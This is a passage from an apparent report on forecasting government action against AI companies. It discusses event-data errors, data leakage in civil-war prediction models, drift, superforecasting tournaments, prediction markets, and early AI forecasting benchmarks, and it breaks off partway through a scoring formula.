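**Missed events.** An earlier comparison with human-coded events in Nigeria found that Phoenix, a dictionary-based dataset, caught between 0 and 30 percent of events, depending on their type. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for ICEWS. In the Pakistan test, a classifier trained on 1,000 examples did well on assassinations (an F1 score of 0.84) but badly on threats of violence (0.21). The test included only 12 threats, so the second figure is very rough. Still, threats seem to be among the hardest events to code, and they may be the most useful for forecasting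 state action on AI.

**Growth in coverage.** Suppose a country has 100 protests every month. If a dataset adds local newspapers and goes from recording 20 protests a month this year to 40 a month next year, protests will seem to have doubled. GDELT expanded its sources without fully explaining how, so a rise in its counts is hard to interpret. ICEWS kept a more consistent set of sources for nearly 25 years.

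A change of software can have the same effect. POLECAT records police and military mobilization much more often than ICEWS did, because its models count the presence of police at a protest as a mobilization. A forecaster who joined the two datasets would see a surge in mobilization that never happened. Similarly, a count of reported threats against AI companies would probably rise with media interest in AI, even if officials made no more threats than before.

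Hand-coded data have fewer of these errors but depend on the same news. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that UCDP's locations and death counts are accurate enough for forecasts by map cell. The amount of unreported violence is much harder to estimate, because it varies with reporters' access and what editors consider newsworthy.

### Do newer language models solve these problems?

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open language models could sort events into 15 types. Given only the names of the types, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.46, about the same as an older dictionary-based program. A codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the models' average to 0.63. A specialized system with hand-written rules for choosing between types reached 0.82.

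One difficulty was distinguishing between announcing an action and carrying it out. In this scheme, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging it as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as a concession. A dataset on AI would likewise need separate categories for a threat to ban a model, the ban itself and its withdrawal.

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the codebook without changing their content. This changed 21 percent of the models' answers, although overall accuracy only moved from 61.9 to 62.5 percent. Two researchers could therefore use the same model and the same rules, report nearly the same accuracy, and produce different datasets. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Researchers can run the same test on any model and have people check the answers that change.

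*Measurement of event data from text* (2025), a review of newer systems, identifies other problems that remain in POLECAT. Some people and organizations have no Wikipedia article, and new ones may not get one right away. This could affect a recently founded AI company or government office. POLECAT also relies on machine translation, which loses information, especially from languages with little training data.

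Better language models should reduce misreadings, and with suitable instructions they could identify many duplicates. But they can't recover an event that no source reported, and changes in news coverage can still be mistaken for changes in the world.

### Public records of state action on AI

Forecasters of state action on AI don't have to depend on the news, because governments publish much of what they do.

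Official registers, such as the US Federal Register, are the most reliable source because they give the exact text, the agency, the legal authority and the date. They cover formal acts such as rules and executive orders, but not everything an agency tells a company to do.

Legislation trackers list bills and their progress. Most bills never become law, so the number introduced is a better measure of legislators' interest than of state action. A tracker may also list one member's symbolic proposal in the same way as a bill the government supports, and it leaves out actions that need no new law.

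Export-control lists are a good source of data on compute controls because they name the foreign companies that need a license to receive certain goods and show when each was added. However, governments usually keep individual licensing decisions confidential, so a list doesn't show how strictly officials apply it. A government could tighten controls considerably by refusing more licenses, without changing the list.

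The AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is closer to event data. It collects news articles and uses AI to summarize and classify them. One entry, *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling*, describes a government act against a company, yet the monitor classifies it as an "AI Hazard", meaning that an AI system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so.

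According to the explanation, also written by AI, the article describes no harm or malfunction caused by Anthropic's systems, but the designation itself suggests a possible danger. The entry still lists reputational and economic harm, with business as the affected group. Those labels fit the harm a blacklisting could do to Anthropic, but not a hazard from its AI. The categories also don't show which agency acted, under what law, or whether the measure was in force after the court ruling.

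The entry would mislead a forecaster in two ways. The Pentagon was maintaining an earlier designation, so recording this as a new crackdown would count the same crackdown twice. And if the forecaster used the monitor's entries to measure security incidents, the government's action would appear among its own predictors. One entry can't show how common such errors are, but anyone using the monitor to measure incidents should first remove entries about government acts.

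### What public records leave out

Some of the most forceful actions may never appear in an official register. For example, the US government did not publish the export directive that made Anthropic suspend a model. Outsiders learn of such directives only if the company, an official or a journalist reveals them, which may happen long after the decision.

Private threats are even harder to find, and the missing ones are not a random sample. Suppose officials privately threaten AI companies 20 times. In 15 cases, the company gives in and nobody else finds out. In the other five, the company refuses and the dispute becomes public, and the government carries out its threat four times. In the public record, the government carries out 80 percent of its threats, but the true figure is 20 percent. The 80 percent figure is a reasonable guide once a dispute is public, but it would badly mislead a company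 that had just received a private threat.

Governments also prepare actions and then drop them. Reporters learned of the AI order whose signing ceremony the White House canceled in May 2026, but officials probably abandon many plans without coverage. A dataset of completed actions can't show how often governments drop draft orders, so a forecaster who hears of a new draft has no base rate.

### What a usable dataset would contain

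A dataset for forecasting state action on AI would need at least the following information about each case:

| Field | What to record | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agency and the legal power it used | Confusing a government act with an AI incident |
| Target | Each company affected | Attributing the action to the wrong company |
| Action | The rung on the takeover, compute or crackdown ladder | Treating a contract and a takeover as the same event |
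| Status | Threatened, prepared, ordered, in force, suspended, withdrawn or dropped | Counting a threat as a completed action |
| Dates | When officials decided, when the measure took effect and when the public learned of it | Giving a model information that was not yet public |
| Episode | A shared number for all reports and steps in one dispute | Counting one action several times |
| Evidence | Official text, company filing or news report | Giving a rumor the same weight as a published order |

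The dataset would also need a row for every government and month in which nothing happened, so that forecasters could calculate a base rate. Each published version should stay available unchanged, because later corrections could otherwise make old forecasts look better or worse than they were.

State actions on AI are far less common than protests, so people could code all of them. The Pakistan dataset contains nearly 30,000 hand-coded events, many more than a dataset on AI is likely to need. Language models could search the news and official documents for possible cases, and two people could then code each one separately and compare their answers.

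Researchers could also estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two sources. Suppose that news reports reveal 20 orders against AI companies, company filings reveal 15, and ten orders appear in both. News reports then include ten of the 15 orders in the filings, or two-thirds. If they include the same share of all orders, the total is about 30. The two sources together contain 25, so about five are missing. This assumes that the sources are independent, but journalists read company filings, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Orders secret enough to stay out of both sources would put the estimate further below the true total.

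## Why forecasts fail on new data

Some forecasting models do well on past cases but fail on new data. One possible cause is a faulty test that made the model look more accurate than it was. The other is drift, where the model did work but the conditions that precede a crisis have since changed. A careful check of the test can expose the first problem before anyone relies on the model, but no test on past data can rule out drift.

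### How answers leak into a test

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model before the test. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. One medical model, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

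In political data, leakage often comes from ignoring chronological order. If researchers assign country-years to the training and test data at random, a model may learn from Syria in 2013 and 2015 and then "forecast" Syria in 2014. If they hold out a fifth of the country-years this way, a test case from the middle of the period has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one adjacent year in the training data. Because wars tend to last several years, the model can often get the test case right by repeating the adjacent year's outcome.

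### The random forest that seemed to predict civil war

The best-known dispute over leakage in this field concerns *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016). A random forest combines many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, it can easily detect a risk that rises and then falls as a variable increases. Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.94 for their random forest on new data, well above the scores of most older models.

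Critics soon found that the original code had made its predictions for the same cases the forest had learned from. Another problem involved cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg objected that Muchlinski and colleagues had used a single round of it both to choose the model's settings and to estimate its error. The settings that score best in that round do so partly by luck, so their score overstates how well the model will predict new cases.

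In a comment, Yu Wang (2018) also criticized the paper's methods but still found that complex models were far better than logistic regression. Muchlinski and colleagues replied to both critiques and revised their code.

The revised code still contained the largest error. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) traced it to how Muchlinski and colleagues had handled missing data. More than 95 percent of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with software that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test data together and let it use the column that recorded whether a war had begun. The estimated values in the test data therefore reflected whether a war had begun, and the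 random forest used those values to predict that same outcome.

Agricultural exports as a share of the economy show why this helped the random forest most. War and peace cases overlapped considerably on this variable in the original data, but their filled-in values did not overlap at all, and those for peace fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn to predict peace for values in that range. Logistic regression can't, because it assumes that a higher value always pushes the risk in the same direction.

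Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with invented data. They generated an "income" figure for 1,000 cases with an onset and 1,000 without one, setting the two groups' averages one standard deviation apart. The best possible model would classify about 69 percent of these cases correctly. With 95 percent of the test values missing, a fair test should show about 51 percent accuracy. But with the faulty method, measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

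They then repeated the 2016 comparison without the leak. The three logistic regression models carry the names of the researchers whose variables they use.

| Model | Reported AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.54 |

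The correction shows that the original test gave no reason to prefer the random forest. The corrected figures are still not good estimates of how well any of these models would do with complete data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a test set with 95 percent of its values missing is a poor one, however carefully researchers fill the gaps.

### Leakage in other civil war models

Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 12 other papers that forecast civil war, tested the forecasts on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and the same four had leakage.

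Two of the papers reused data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values. In Wang's comment, the best model's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.82 after correction, compared with 0.81 for the best logistic regression. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, logistic regression scored higher, 0.80 to 0.77. The other paper, by Colaresi and Mahmood, had reported AUCs of 0.91 for its random forest and 0.77 for Fearon and Laitin's older model. The corrected figures were 0.75 and 0.79.

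The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a different kind of leak. Several of its predictors, including the number of civil wars in progress, in effect recorded the outcome itself. Its best models were 99.0 percent accurate, compared with 86.1 percent for always predicting peace. Without the leak, the best complex models reached 97.4 percent, while predicting that each country would remain at war or at peace as in the previous year scored 97.5 percent.

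The 12 papers are a small sample from 2016 to 2021, so complex models may still improve conflict forecasts. The papers had all passed peer review at leading journals, and Kapoor and Narayanan had to run the code to find errors that nobody could have found by reading them.

### What 11 onsets can show

Even without leakage, a test can mislead if it contains too few events. In 2020, the political scientists Blair and Sambanis reported that a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate outperformed several alternatives, with an AUC of 0.85. Their test data contained only 11 civil war onsets. Moving one onset from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.09.

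Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the model. The intervals for the four models compared with it were almost the same, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Beger, Morgan and Ward had already objected to how Blair and Sambanis calculated the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of onsets caught against the rate of false alarms. With 11 onsets, this curve rises in steps. Blair and Sambanis smoothed it by assuming that the model's scores follow bell curves. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, using the unsmoothed curve completely changed the results. Blair and Sambanis published a rebuttal. The exchange was partly about whether theory helps researchers forecast conflict, and a test with 11 onsets was too small to settle that question.

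### A 2026 model with an AUC of 0.95

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest. Its abstract omits how the researchers split the data into training and test cases, and without that the score means little. Other figures in the abstract also raise doubts.

The data contain 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, a rate of 11.4 percent, which is about six times PITF's rate of onsets. The data may reflect a much broader definition of instability, or they may include every year of a continuing crisis as a new event. In the second case, a model could score well just by predicting that crises continue.

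Two of the most important predictors were population size and income per person. Both change slowly, so together they nearly identify a country. If the researchers split the data at random, the random forest could predict a country's outcomes in the held-out years from its outcomes in other years.

The data also cover 265 "countries and territories", which is odd because the United Nations has only 193 member states. The extra entries may come from the World Bank files the researchers used, which also contain rows for groups of countries, such as "Sub-Saharan Africa". If the researchers left those rows in, the same crisis could appear under both a country and its region, with one copy in the training data and the other in the test data.

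This doesn't prove that the test was faulty, but before relying on the model, officials should ask what its AUC was on onsets in years after the training data ended, and how much better it did than a forecast of no change. The abstract's claim that the model identifies risks 6 to 12 months ahead also needs support, because yearly data can't easily show a lead time in months.

### How PITF's model did in other periods

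A model that passes a fair test can become less accurate later. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested how well PITF's model, known for its accuracy of more than 80 percent, predicted instability in different periods. The model's performance varied substantially. It was best in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their out-of-sample test, and relatively poor in the most recent period.

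The model's performance could have peaked partly because Goldstone and colleagues chose its variables using data up to 2003. But that choice would have helped the model in every period before 2003, not just from 1995. It can explain some of the later decline, but not why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades. That pattern fits a real change in the causes of instability.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010, did not fully account for the decline. The uprisings seemed an obvious explanation because they hit several autocracies, and PITF's model rated full autocracies as the safest regime type. A single wave of crises there could have ruined the model's score.

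They found similar problems with two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings, which Chenoweth had helped to build, and one of armed conflict. Similar problems in three models with different targets are harder to put down to chance than one model's poor decade, although the same world events affected all three. For example, if a model scored an AUC of 0.85 in one decade and 0.75 in the next, with 21 onsets in each, as in PITF's original test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five even if its underlying accuracy had not changed.

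Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, and they warn against treating successful predictions as proof of a theory. Goldstone and colleagues, for example, took the predictive power of regime type as a sign that divided elites endanger states. If their model succeeded only in a particular period, that explanation may apply only to that period.

### PRIO's forecasts after nine years

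Other forecasts have held up better. In 2011, researchers at PRIO published the probability of armed conflict in every country for each year up to 2050. Their model used poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and the history of conflict in each country and its neighbors. Before publishing, they fitted it to data from 1970 to 2000 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2009. According to *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, it had an AUC of 0.937.

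Two of the researchers later co-wrote *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), which compares the published forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) summarizes the results for general readers.

| Test | Alarm threshold | Conflicts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication, 2007–2009 | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
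| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 30% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |
| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

At the same threshold, the published forecasts caught fewer conflicts but also raised fewer false alarms, so the model was predicting conflict less readily but was not clearly worse. A rough calculation supports this. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.937 it should catch about 64 percent of conflicts at a false alarm rate of 3.5 percent, and it caught slightly more. Part of the reason may be that some of the published forecasts were made only a year or two ahead, while those in the earlier test were made seven to nine years ahead.

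Bowlsby and colleagues found problems with this same PRIO model. The two assessments are compatible, because a model can lose accuracy and still be useful. Much of the model's success came from separating countries that have civil wars from those that never do, and countries move between these groups slowly. Nygård and colleagues admit that it was worse at predicting when a war would start. It foresaw conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the war in Sri Lanka, but it had no variable for political upheaval and missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011.

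Hegre and Nygård were judging their own work, but the forecasts had been public since 2011, so they could not improve them afterwards.

Hegre and colleagues (2020) checked VIEWS over a shorter period and found that the forecasts it published from July 2018 to December 2019 did well compared with earlier tests on 2015–2017. Eighteen months is too short to detect the kind of slow decline that affected PITF's model.

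### The VIEWS challenges

VIEWS has also run two competitions for outside researchers. In the first, teams forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main benchmark, a forecast of no change in any country or map cell, beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy. Even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* likewise reports that a decade of progress has improved forecasts of continuing war and peace, but not of sudden changes.

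Common scores favor cautious forecasts when most places stay peaceful, and 87 percent of country-months had no conflict deaths. The models can still be useful, because a forecast of no change can't warn of anything, and the organizers still considered complex models the best individual tools for predicting changes.

For the second challenge, the organizers asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. Suppose one forecast gives a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120. Another gives a 40 percent chance of no deaths and a 60 percent chance of two. Both predict 1.2 deaths on average, but only the first includes a possible catastrophe.

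Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. They delivered the final versions in late June 2024, using data up to April. PRIO (2024) put the forecasts on a public dashboard before the outcomes were known. Because a single year contains few events, each team also had to forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only the data available before that year. The scoring committee planned to give the forecasts for past years and those for 2024–25 roughly equal weight.

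Mittermaier and colleagues' model slightly outperformed simple forecasts in this challenge's 2018–2023 tests, a more encouraging result than those of the first competition. But it doesn't establish how well the model performs under drift, because researchers designing a model in 2024 already knew what had happened in those years.

### Testing forecasts of state action on AI

Drift may be a bigger problem for AI policy than for civil war. A new government can use the same laws very differently, and a serious incident can change what officials consider acceptable. The onsets PITF tried to predict occurred about twice a year worldwide, so it took years to notice that the model had become less accurate. State actions on AI may be just as rare, and a government could change its approach again before forecasters have enough data to detect the first change. Forecasters can still prepare for drift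 in three ways.

In a rolling test, the forecaster picks a past date, builds the model from information available then, forecasts the next year and records the score. The forecaster then moves the date forward a year and repeats the process. The separate scores can show a decline that a single average would hide.

The cut-off dates for training data are easy to get wrong. To forecast December 2018, Mittermaier and colleagues used data up to October 2017, 14 months earlier. But they could train that model only on conditions up to August 2016, because in October 2017 the outcomes 14 months after any later date were not yet known. They also chose the model's settings before the first test year. Forecasters should likewise select variables and fill in missing data using only data available when the forecast is made.

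Forecasters can also drop old data as they move the training window forward. Baillie and colleagues trained each forecast on the previous 25 years and treated the window's length as something to estimate. They chose their predictors using one set of years and tested them on another. Dropping old data suits political instability, which has more than a hundred onsets, but a shorter window on AI policy might contain no events.

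**Forecasts registered in advance.** A rolling test still relies on the forecaster not to use hindsight. Publishing the forecast before the event rules this out, and also ensures that a language model has not already read about the outcome. The forecaster should publish the resolution criteria and the benchmark at the same time, and later report every forecast, because reporting only the best three of 20 would prove very little.

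The simple benchmarks for comparison should include the base rate and a forecast that the government will do what it did last year. Kaufman and colleagues' paper showed that always predicting "no" is too weak a benchmark on its own.

PDRI-DevLab's *Forecasting DOS Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data* (2024) benchmarks forecasts of when the US State Department issues travel advisories. The model's AUC was 0.87 for the exact month and 0.90 for a three-month window. On a measure similar to average precision, it scored 0.31 for the exact month and 0.57 for the three-month window, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random guessing. The exact month was much harder to predict, but the difference is clear only on the second measure.

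This is evidence that models can forecast some state decisions. But the State Department makes the same kind of decision about many countries, which gives a model far more examples than it would have for orders against AI companies.

### How much weight to give recent years

When a government seems to have changed its approach, forecasters have to decide how much weight to give its older record. Suppose a government took the following numbers of compulsory actions against AI companies over ten years, and a new administration took office at the start of year 9.

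| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A rolling test compares three simple forecasting rules. From year 5 onward, each rule forecasts that year's count using only earlier counts, and the test squares the gap between the forecast and the actual count. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Average squared gap, years 5–8 | Average squared gap, years 9–10 | Forecast for year 11 |
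|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past years | 0.26 | 3.41 | 1.0 |
| Average of the last two years | 0.44 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Same as last year | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

The long average did best before the change, because a single year's count is mostly noise, but it did worst afterward. Over all six years, "same as last year" has the lowest error, but only because of its results in years 9 and 10. Two years are too few to show which rule will do best in year 11.

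The increase might be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of five or more of the ten actions falling in the last two years would be 3.3 percent. That is fairly good evidence of a change if the forecaster had decided beforehand to compare the two administrations. It is much weaker evidence if the forecaster noticed the increase first and then looked for an explanation, because there are nine pairs of consecutive years, and the chance that at least one of them would contain five or more actions could be as high as 30 percent. Forecasters should therefore list the events that might change a government's approach, such as an election or a new law, before they look at the counts.

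A compromise is to treat the old record as if it were shorter than it really is. The new forecast is:

forecast = (w × old rate + recent actions) / (w + recent years)

The number of years of evidence that the old record counts as is w. The old rate is 5 actions in 8 years, or 0.625 a year, and the new administration has taken 5 actions in 2 years. The probabilities below assume that actions occur independently.

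| Weight of the old record (w) | Expected actions in year 11 | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years (nothing has changed) | 1.0 | 63% | 8% |
| 2 years (old years count a quarter as much) | 1.6 | 79% | 21% |
| 0 years (the old record is irrelevant) | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |

The choice of w matters much more for some questions than for others. All three forecasters would expect at least one action, but they would disagree widely about whether there will be three or more. A low w makes sense if the new administration has replaced the relevant officials and changed the law. If the same agency still uses the same powers under the same courts, the old record should get more weight.

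Forecasters can also give older years gradually less weight, as VIEWS did with past violence. If a year's weight halves every two years, the forecast for year 11 is 1.7 actions. This method suits a slow change in policy better than a sudden one, because some of the old administration's years still get nearly as much weight as the new administration's.

Weighting a government's own record does not help if the government has never acted. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for countries whose conflict status has never changed. A simple model assigns zero probability of war to a country that has always been at peace, whatever weights the forecaster uses. The forecaster then has to base the estimate on a reference class of similar cases, as for any event that has never happened.

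The forecaster in the invented example should choose w before year 11 begins. If that year passes without any action and w is 2, the expected number of actions for year 12 falls from 1.6 to 1.25. A forecaster who could change w after seeing this might raise it to 8 and claim to have expected a quiet year.

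## Expert judgment, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Forecasters can ask people or machines for a probability instead of building a statistical model, and score the answers later. This works for any question with clear resolution criteria, even if nothing similar has ever happened.

### The ACE tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA tested this approach in a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, had the best forecasts in each of the first two years.

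*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during those years. Volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2 percent, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

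The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice those on the usual scale, and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
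| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in a team helped more than training did. Midway through the time a question was open, the superforecasters' error score was about half that of untrained people working alone. The superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in their second year, as they would have if luck had put them at the top in the first. But they were not chosen at random, and they worked alongside other excellent forecasters, so the experiment can't separate their own ability from the effect of their teams.

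The project also used an algorithm to combine individual forecasts. Its best-known version gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50 percent, a step called extremizing. Without this step, the average tends to be too cautious because each person has only part of the available information and forecasts cautiously as a result.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

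The project is famous for the claim that its superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30 percent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the evidence and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the public and simple models, but no robust evidence that they beat experts, including analysts with classified information.

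The 30 percent figure compares two methods as well as two groups of people. The project's algorithm combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters, while the analysts traded contracts on the same questions in an internal prediction market. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, their lead over the analysts was small, so much of the 30 percent may come from a better way of combining forecasts. The analysts' market may also have had too little trading to work well, and many analysts would have been forecasting outside their specialty.

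### What judgment can and can't do

Judgment suits questions with few past cases because people can use evidence that nobody has turned into a variable. A forecaster who read in May 2026 that the White House had canceled the signing of its AI order could immediately lower their estimate of the odds of a mandatory review. A statistical model would have needed data on earlier canceled signings and what followed them.

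For rare events, though, it is very hard to tell good judgment from bad. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 3 percent. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0004. That difference would reach twice its standard error, the usual test for ruling out chance, after about 400 independent questions, and few forecasters will ever answer that many about government takeovers.

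Long horizons are another weakness. The longest question in Mellers and colleagues' data was open for 418 days, and every group was much less accurate in a question's first week than in its last. These results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2035 will be.

Vague wording can also ruin a good forecast. Even the staff of Metaculus, who write questions professionally, annulled 30 of 327 questions in a tournament in early 2026.

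### Are prediction markets reliable?

*The knowability of the future*, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, is the largest test so far, covering about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. However, the abstract, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), also reports systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas", which could include state action on AI.

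Calibration is also an easy standard to meet. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that a market giving every sports team a 50 percent chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Forecasts should also beat a simple alternative, and markets don't always do so. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) give one example in their title, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*. Diseases spread in fairly regular ways and leave plenty of data, which gives a simple model an advantage it would not have in forecasting a one-off political decision.

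Skilled forecasters may still beat a market on politics. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket the day before the election. This is weak evidence, because Good Judgment sells superforecasts and the test covered only 16 races. The superforecasters and Polymarket favored the same candidate in all but one of them, and a national swing can move many races at once.

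### The scored record on AI policy

Few forecasting sites have focused on AI policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched one of the first, Foretell, in 2020. It became INFER in 2022, when a University of Maryland research laboratory took it over, and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Volunteers estimate probabilities for questions of interest to US policymakers, and the site combines their estimates into a crowd forecast.

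The RAND Forecasting Initiative's final crowd forecast gave a 1 percent chance that the federal government would enact a law substantively regulating AI before 2026, and no qualifying law was enacted. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The question's criteria accepted laws that prohibit particular uses of AI, so forecasters might have disagreed about whether the act counted, but the question's introduction ruled it out.

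*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) was a Metaculus question about the large, general-purpose models behind chatbots. The 92 forecasters' final probability was 99 percent, and the answer was yes.

Both forecasts were the last ones before the questions closed. By then, Congress had almost no time left to pass a law and the EU had already adopted its own, so it was easy to be accurate. A fair test would score forecasts made six months or a year earlier.

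The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the next 12 months and later grades them. By its count, 33 of 69 predictions since 2018 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. It doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. In its breakdown by topic for 2018 to 2024, counting partial hits as half, it scored 67 percent on policy and 38 percent on geopolitics, but there were only six policy predictions and four on geopolitics.

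These categories don't separate state action from other events. The full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* contains about 11 graded predictions on what governments, politicians or international bodies would do:

| Type of prediction | Hits | Partly right | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would act | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| They would do little, or less than expected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

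Only one prediction of government action clearly came true, which was that American or British regulators would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. In the other eight cases, governments did less than predicted or acted later. For example, no rich country blocked an American or Chinese purchase of a leading machine-learning company by the 2019 deadline.

This suggests that the State of AI Report predicted too much state action, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the report deliberately makes bold predictions, which usually fail because nothing happens. Second, some of its predictions came true late. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war. This had not happened a year later, but it had by 2022.

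The scores may also miss errors in the other direction, because they cover only the questions forecasters were asked. None of the 69 predictions was that the US government would blacklist a leading American AI company or make one suspend a model, but by mid-2026 it had done both.

The record is far too short to show whether forecasters' probabilities are accurate. If forecasters gave 20 percent on questions where the true rate was 10 percent, it would take about 36 independent questions for that error to reach twice its standard error. The record consists of two resolved questions with probabilities, both scored at the last moment, and 11 predictions without probabilities. The ACX contest question on a US safety measure, which stood at 21 percent in July, will probably add another "no".

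### Questions that can only resolve early as "yes"

As this record grows, anyone who scores only the resolved questions could easily conclude, wrongly, that forecasters expected far too little state action. A question about whether a government will act before 2030 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but as "no" only when the deadline passes. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 such questions a 20 percent chance, and governments have acted in five cases by the end of 2026. Only those five questions will have resolved, all as "yes", so the 20 percent forecasts will look far too low.

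*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that this matters in practice. Of the 2,018 Metaculus events in its data, only 35 had resolved early and had scheduled dates that were still in the future when the researchers collected the data. Including those 35 visibly changed the measured calibration. The solution is to score a question only after its original deadline, whatever the answer. The EU question resolved in July 2024, but its deadline was the end of 2025, so it should not have entered the record until then.

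### AI forecasters in 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that breaks the question into parts, searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them. In 2026, the best AI forecasters caught up with top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, FutureEval, that compares bots with professional forecasters whom it chooses for their records. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions and used the median of their forecasts for yes-or-no questions. For these, the score was:

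score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

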